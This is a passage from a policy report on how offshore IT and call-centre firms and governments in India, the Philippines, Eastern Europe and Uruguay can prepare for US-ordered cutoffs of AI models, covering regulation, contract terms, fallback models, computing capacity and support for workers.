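The Philippine central bank's Circular 1203, from October 2024, is closer to the planning method above. Banks must identify their critical functions, decide how much disruption each can tolerate and map what the functions depend on, according to RegAlert's *Circular No. 1203* (2024). They have three years to phase this in and must describe their approach in their annual reports. Manila Bulletin (2024) reports that the circular also ties this work to how banks manage outside suppliers. A proper map would show whether a bank's chatbot, call centre and fraud checks all use the same model. But the circular applies to Philippine banks, so it does not cover a Cebu call centre whose only client is a retailer in Texas.

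For offshore firms with European clients, the strictest rules are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. These companies must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. For critical functions, they also need an exit plan and a contract that obliges the supplier to keep working during a transition period. A Ukrainian firm that maintains a German bank's payment software will find these terms in its contract. A firm that only provides telephone staff may not be covered, because DORA applies to digital and data services.

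DORA also lets European supervisors inspect the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including TCS and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Under that list, European supervisors directly oversee TCS's continuity planning but not that of the developers whose models it depends on.

ISO 22301 is a voluntary international standard for continuity management, and clients often ask offshore providers for a certificate. To earn one, a firm has to analyse the harm each interruption would do, set recovery times, prepare and rehearse plans, and undergo outside audits. The standard does not prescribe recovery times and has no specific requirements for AI models. A call centre could therefore be certified with a plan for typhoons but none for losing its AI assistant. A client concerned about this can ask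 for the results of the firm's last rehearsal without its main model.

### What to put in the contract

After the June withdrawal, Iti Choudary of the research firm Everest Group told Moneycontrol to expect contract reviews for systems that rely on the most advanced versions of Claude. A review should start with how much notice the firm gets before a model is withdrawn. OpenAI promises at least six months before it retires a generally available model and Anthropic promises 60 days, while a preview model may disappear with two weeks' notice, according to Kim. A service provider that gets two months' warning shouldn't promise its client three. It also needs its software suppliers to name the models in their products and announce any change, because a call centre can't test a replacement it doesn't know about.

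Exit terms should let the firm take its prompts, test cases, conversation records and any training data in a form that other software can read. They should also require continued access to those records after the service ends, since Nayara and the Amsterdam bank both lost access to their records when they lost the service. A government order could override such a clause, so the firm also needs its own copies.

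Offshore firms are in their weakest position on liability. An 18-day cutoff would cost the call centre in the example about $35,000 in lost billing and discounts. If the call centre pays $4,000 a month for the assistant and the supplier refunds the days without service, it gets back $2,400. Large buyers may negotiate more compensation, but hardly any supplier will accept unlimited liability for a government order.

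The provider has a better chance of limiting what it owes the client. The two sides could list the models the service depends on and approve a fallback for each, including where it stores data. They could then suspend penalties for, for example, ten working days after an outside decision removes a listed model, provided the call centre switches to the fallback within two hours. Without that condition, the provider would have little reason to prepare. In return for the suspension, the client gets a tested backup.

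### What a small firm can afford

A hypothetical software firm with ten programmers, each billing 160 hours a month at $30, bills $48,000 a month. If the programmers use AI for half of their work and are 30 per cent more productive in those hours, an 18-day cutoff costs the firm about $3,700. A good fallback would reduce that loss by about $3,000. A second subscription for every programmer, at $20 each a month, costs $2,400 a year, so it pays for itself only if such a cutoff happens in about four years out of five, or if ordinary outages are costly too.

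It makes more sense for the firm to open a pay-per-use account with a second model provider, ask clients to approve it, and spend a few dollars a month on test requests. The firm should also put model names in one settings file instead of scattering them through its programs. For a simple program, the change Kim measured was only six lines. Free open-source gateways exist, but a firm with one or two AI programs can probably switch by hand.

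A 30-seat call centre usually buys its AI inside another company's product and can't choose the model. It can ask the supplier which model the product uses, what backup the supplier has and when that backup was last tested. It can also keep its own fallback, such as a folder of saved replies and a current copy of the client's rules that agents can search without AI. Keeping these up to date might take a supervisor an afternoon a month.

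## What can governments do?

A firm can arrange a fallback model, but it can't negotiate with Washington, pay for a national model or insure its staff against unemployment. Governments have asked the United States for assurances of access, funded their own models, built computing capacity and supported workers. The first three mostly protect against a cutoff, and only support for workers does much about replacement.

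### Assurances from Washington

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, raised the June order with American officials at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying they replied that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan called this an understanding and then an assurance. In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he instead said the Americans had undertaken to ensure that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners".

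Seth's article words the assurance so that any Indian firm could keep a model it already used, but ANI's wording would allow this only for trusted partners. Nobody has explained publicly whether "trusted partners" means India as a whole or particular companies, so a provider in Pune can't tell whether the assurance covers it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick granted the first exemptions a day later, to approved organisations rather than countries.

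Neither wording covers delayed access to a new model. ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, promised only "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. The day after Krishnan spoke, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners. This was consistent with the assurance, since nobody lost a model they already had. Neither government appears to have published a text of the assurance.

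Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to models. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and 25 had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India signed on 20 February, according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026), and the Philippines joined in April. Poland and Romania are covered through the EU, for which the Commission signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members, not including Uruguay or Ukraine.

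The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists "frontier foundation models" among the technologies its signatories want to work on together. The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which commits them only to trying. They also agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access", a phrase an American official could cite to defend a cutoff.

Membership did not exempt countries from the June order. India and the Philippines had both joined by then, but the Commerce Department barred their citizens along with everyone else's. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies and ensuring American dominance "are not mutually exclusive".

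That month, 35 countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They say they want to promote innovation and intend to expand access to computing power, but they do not guarantee anyone access to a particular model.

India went further on 15 November, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries. The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) does not list the Philippines among the signatories. The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure, including software, need protection, and they plan five working groups. They took on no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the text grants no automatic access to controlled technology. The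 declaration mainly aims to keep technology away from hostile buyers, but offshore providers need a commitment to keep friendly buyers supplied.

India and the United States also discussed AI in November, but outside their formal trade negotiations, an Indian commerce ministry official said in Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026). A trade agreement would normally include a procedure for settling disputes, but it would also normally let each side take measures for its own security, and the US government justified the June order on security grounds. India would probably have a better chance of winning a notice period for existing users, or an exemption for offshore staff of approved clients, than a ban on cutoffs. Even a month's notice would let most firms test another model and switch to it.

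President Trump has since signalled that he will limit how much he shares. On 20 November he announced that the Quad countries (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) would develop advanced AI together, but he limited American participation and said he wanted the technology developed in the United States, according to Prokerala's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026).

Assurances cost little money, but partners give up other things. The Philippines is setting aside land for a 1,619-hectare industrial hub. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Pax Silica* (2026) complained that details about the hub were scant. CEC Phils, an environmental group that strongly opposes the project, warns in *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) of lost farmland and strain on water and electricity supplies. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is much friendlier to the initiative but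 finds few tangible outcomes and says that the partnerships with companies still need to be finalised. Even if the hub succeeds in making chips and processing minerals, it will not keep an AI assistant running in a Cebu call centre.

India could lose its fallback models. Rhodium Group's October 2026 study *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds Chinese models attractive for India's own AI development. The San Francisco signatories did not name China or publish a list of banned suppliers, but if Washington later asked its partners to avoid Chinese models, Indian firms would lose most of the strongest open-weight models in exchange for an unenforceable promise.

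### Public money for domestic models

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.3 billion over five years, according to Suri in *India's AI Puzzle*. The government later chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. In early 2026 Sarvam released two open-weight models that it trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

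Benchmark scores from that period give a rough idea of the gap. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and τ²-bench tests whether it can serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company while following company rules.

| Model | Fixes software faults | Serves simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 45% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (China) | 61% | 55% |
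| Devstral 2 (France) | 72% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (United States) | 77% | 85% |

The developers tested their models with different supporting software, so small differences in scores mean little. The large ones fit TechRepublic's finding that India has few proven models for advanced coding. Sarvam's model was 32 points behind Claude on repairs and 17 points behind on customer service, where it beat the Chinese model. American models have improved a great deal since those tests. An Indian call centre could plausibly fall back on Sarvam for routine questions, but a software team would notice the drop at once. IT services bring in about two thirds of the Indian industry's exports.

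The main benefit of a domestic model is that it would keep working through a cutoff, as any downloaded model would. It doesn't protect workers from replacement. If Sarvam's next model serves customers as well as Claude does, clients can use it to replace Indian customer service agents too. A domestic model also doesn't help programmers who have to use the client's model.

Poland and Romania can draw on European programmes as well as national ones. The EU is funding "AI factories", supercomputing centres that give start-ups and small companies computing time and technical help. Poland has two, in Poznań and Kraków, and Romania has one. Another project, OpenEuroLLM, has about €37 million from the EU and other funders to build open models for all official EU languages. In Poland, volunteers and a Kraków supercomputing centre developed the Bielik models, and the digital ministry paid for another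 family, PLLuM. Researchers in Bucharest have adapted foreign open-weight models to Romanian.

Most of these models are small and work best in the local language, so they suit a Polish town hall better than a Kraków service centre that keeps a German parent's accounts. The best European fallback for coding is Devstral 2, made by a private company, Mistral. The small version has 24 billion parameters, fits on one data-centre chip and fixed 68 per cent of the software faults. A Romanian software firm could run it without public money, but national programmes help by training engineers to install and adapt such models.

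Chile's national AI centre launched Latam-GPT, a shared Latin American model, in February 2026 with help from institutions in several countries, including Uruguay. It cost only about $550,000 because the team started from Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 open-weight model, and trained it further on regional material. It covers the region's history and ways of speaking better than most foreign models do, but it cannot replace a Montevideo programmer's coding assistant.

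### Computing capacity

Domestic models need computing capacity, and India is adding it very fast. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion in data-centre investment commitments over the past year. Operators will probably at least triple their working capacity within three years. The government offers a 20-year tax holiday, and states add concessions on land, electricity and duties. Mumbai is the second-cheapest large data-centre hub in the world to build in, after Shanghai.

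Most of this capacity will serve customers elsewhere. Rhodium finds that India severely underuses its existing computing power, even at subsidised rates, and expects the new data centres mainly to expand global cloud services. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced some of the largest projects, and all three would have to obey American government orders at their Indian sites too. Trump has also threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, which could slow construction.

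The IndiaAI Mission's own scheme gives India more control. It subsidises time on chips that approved private companies run in India. More than 38,000 chips are available at about 65 rupees ($0.76) an hour, according to Business Standard (2026). That is a quarter of the $3 commercial rate used earlier for the call centre's fallback model, and it would cut the monthly cost of the centre's two chips from $4,320 to $1,100.

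Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) reports a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, but Indian press reports have put the idle share of the scheme's existing chips at more than three quarters. Start-ups may lack the engineers to use the chips, or may find that an American model accessed through an API is cheaper and better than anything they could run themselves.

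Chips that sit idle in normal times could be useful in a cutoff. If three quarters of the 38,000 are free, the government could lend out 28,500. If two chips can run a small model for 80 support agents, that would be enough for more than a million agents. The strongest open-weight models need eight chips each. If each set of eight served 50 programmers at a time, the same 28,500 chips would support about 178,000 programmers, fewer than a third of TCS's workforce. So India could probably keep its call centres running this way, but only its most urgent programming work.

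A reserve of this kind would cost little because the chips already exist. But the subsidy is for start-ups, researchers, educational institutions and other eligible users, so the government would have to open it to exporters and let them rehearse before an emergency. India would still depend on Nvidia for new chips.

Rhodium identifies two further problems. Chinese AI developers are short of chips and will want to rent India's spare ones as long as American export controls don't cover remote use. If Washington extended the controls to it, Indian operators would have to check their customers or risk losing their own chip supply. Domestic opposition may also grow, because states justified their incentives with promises of jobs that data centres cannot deliver, and residents worry about land, water and electricity. The grid is also struggling, and in the second quarter of 2026 India discarded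 11 per cent of its solar generation because the network couldn't carry it.

### Should India build or apply?

Indian technology leaders disagree about whether the country should spend this money on models at all. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, has called for a ten-year national mission for technological resilience, extending well beyond apps to operating systems and chips. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys who now invests in start-ups, wants the state to put far more money into Indian research and young technology companies. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of Infosys, argued in 2024 that India should leave huge models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on building small models and putting AI to use across the country.

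The advice of all three men would benefit their own businesses. Zoho competes with Microsoft and Google, Pai invests in companies that public money would help, and Infosys earns fees for installing other companies' models.

Nilekani has the stronger argument on cost. India's $1.3 billion covers five years of chips, research and training, while the leading American companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Rhodium also finds that India has run into obstacles in trying to build frontier models from scratch. Even if India succeeded, foreign clients would have little reason to switch to its models.

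The June order strengthened Vembu's and Pai's case. Nilekani's advice assumes that others will keep selling their models to India, and for 18 days Anthropic could not sell its best one. But the order does not show that India needs a frontier model. Most routine export work can run on an open-weight model from anywhere, if Indian engineers can host, adapt and repair it.

The disagreement depends partly on whether good open-weight models keep appearing. If they do, Nilekani's approach is safe enough for exporters and much cheaper. If Chinese and American developers stop releasing the weights of their best models, India will need people who have trained a large model, and it can't develop that expertise in a few months. Sarvam is worth funding as insurance against that, even while its models are behind. Defence and public services have a stronger case for an Indian model than exporters do, because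 the government chooses their software.

### Retraining, income support and first jobs

India's PM Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana, an employment programme approved in July 2025, has a budget of about 994 billion rupees, nearly ten times that of the IndiaAI Mission. It pays people in their first formal job up to 15,000 rupees and employers up to 3,000 rupees a month for each additional worker, normally for two years. New graduates at the large IT companies earn roughly 25,000 to 33,000 rupees a month, so the employer subsidy covers about a tenth of their pay.

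That is probably too little to change hiring much when clients expect discounts of 25 to 40 per cent. Employers also receive the payment only if their total staff grows, and most of the graduates TCS hired in the September quarter replaced other people. The scheme covers jobs that start before August 2027, and nobody can yet separate the jobs it created from those employers would have filled anyway.

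| Scheme | What it offers | Results or limits |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSkills Prime, India | Online courses in AI and other digital skills | About 1.86 million sign-ups and 337,000 completions by mid-2025 |
| PM Internship Scheme, India | A year at a large company on 5,000 rupees a month | About 127,000 places in the first round, and some 8,700 interns joined |
| JobStart, Philippines | Training and an internship of up to three months | For people aged 18 to 24 with under a year's experience |
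| Unemployment benefit, Philippines | Half of insured pay | Two months at most, and a low ceiling on insured pay |

Fewer than one in five people who signed up for FutureSkills Prime had finished a course, and finishing one doesn't show that someone got a better job. The internship scheme offers a stipend of 5,000 rupees, which hardly covers rent in Bengaluru, and only about 7 per cent of its places led to an intern starting work.

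Stricter studies are not encouraging either. A 2017 review of trials of job programmes in developing countries, by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, found that training typically put only two or three more people into work for every hundred who took part. Help with recruitment can do better when employers are short of staff. In a randomised trial in northern India, the economist Robert Jensen arranged for recruiters to visit villages and tell young women about call-centre and back-office jobs. After three years, women in those villages were more likely to be working or studying, and less likely to have married, than women in villages the recruiters had not visited. But the trial took place in the 2000s, when the industry was growing quickly, and recruiters can't fill jobs that clients have automated.

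Income support is limited in both countries. The Philippine unemployment benefit goes to people who have lost their jobs, so agents on floating status, like those at TTEC, probably get nothing for up to six months. India's unemployment insurance pays half of earnings for up to 90 days, but only to workers covered by the state insurance scheme, whose pay ceiling of 21,000 rupees a month excludes nearly all programmers. Under India's labour code, in force since November 2025, employers must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker they retrench. Workers who resign under pressure do not receive this money.

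The Philippines also uses tax to make staff cheaper. Exporters that choose one of its incentive schemes can deduct an extra 50 per cent of the cost of direct labour from their taxable income. At a 20 per cent tax rate, that saves about 10 per cent of the wage. Exporters that choose a 5 per cent tax on gross income instead don't get the deduction. The government could extend it to entry-level staff at every provider, but it would lose revenue and subsidise many jobs that were never in danger.

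Replacement and cutoffs call for different kinds of support. An agent whose client has bought an automated phone line needs time and money to find another occupation, while one left idle because a model is unavailable for 18 days needs pay until work resumes. Germany's short-time work scheme handles temporary losses of this kind by paying employees at least 60 per cent of the net pay they lose when their hours fall. A similar scheme in the Philippines would protect staff during a cutoff and let providers keep trained agents. It would be unsuitable for permanent replacement, because it would pay people to wait for jobs that were not coming back.

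### Why Uruguay can't copy India

The IndiaAI Mission's budget is about 0.03 per cent of India's annual GDP. The same sum would be 1.6 per cent of Uruguay's GDP, which is roughly $80 billion. A large model costs about the same to train in any country, so the expense takes up a much larger share of a small economy's output.

Governments also differ in bargaining power. Rhodium thinks Washington wants India as a market, a manufacturing base and a channel through which Indian IT companies sell American AI worldwide, and expects India to demand reliable access to frontier models in return. Uruguay has little to trade. According to Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026), Paraguay, another small South American economy, became the 26th signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration in October 2026 and offered minerals and hydropower, but neither Paraguay nor the United States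 named any projects or money. Uruguay's electricity is mostly renewable too, so it could make a similar offer, but any assurance it received in return would be no firmer than India's.

Uruguay lacks the money to train a frontier model, but it can buy from suppliers in several countries. The EU recognises its data-protection law as adequate, so Uruguayan firms can handle European customers' records more easily than Indian or Philippine firms can. They could also run a French model on servers in Europe. Ukraine, which can't afford to train a frontier model either, is building its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma.

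A small country's firms can also share a fallback service. Ten of the eight-chip servers described earlier would cost about $2 million a year to rent and, on the same assumption as before, would serve 500 programmers at a time. That would be enough for urgent repairs to clients' systems across much of Uruguay's software industry, but not for its normal work. An industry body such as CUTI could run the service, test the models and get clients' approval in advance, which few ten-person firms could do alone.

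Uruguay has better income support than either of the two large exporters. Dismissed employees can draw unemployment benefits for up to six months, and suspended employees can draw about half their pay for up to four months while keeping their jobs. A Montevideo provider whose staff had no work during a cutoff could suspend them for a few weeks and bring them back when access returned.
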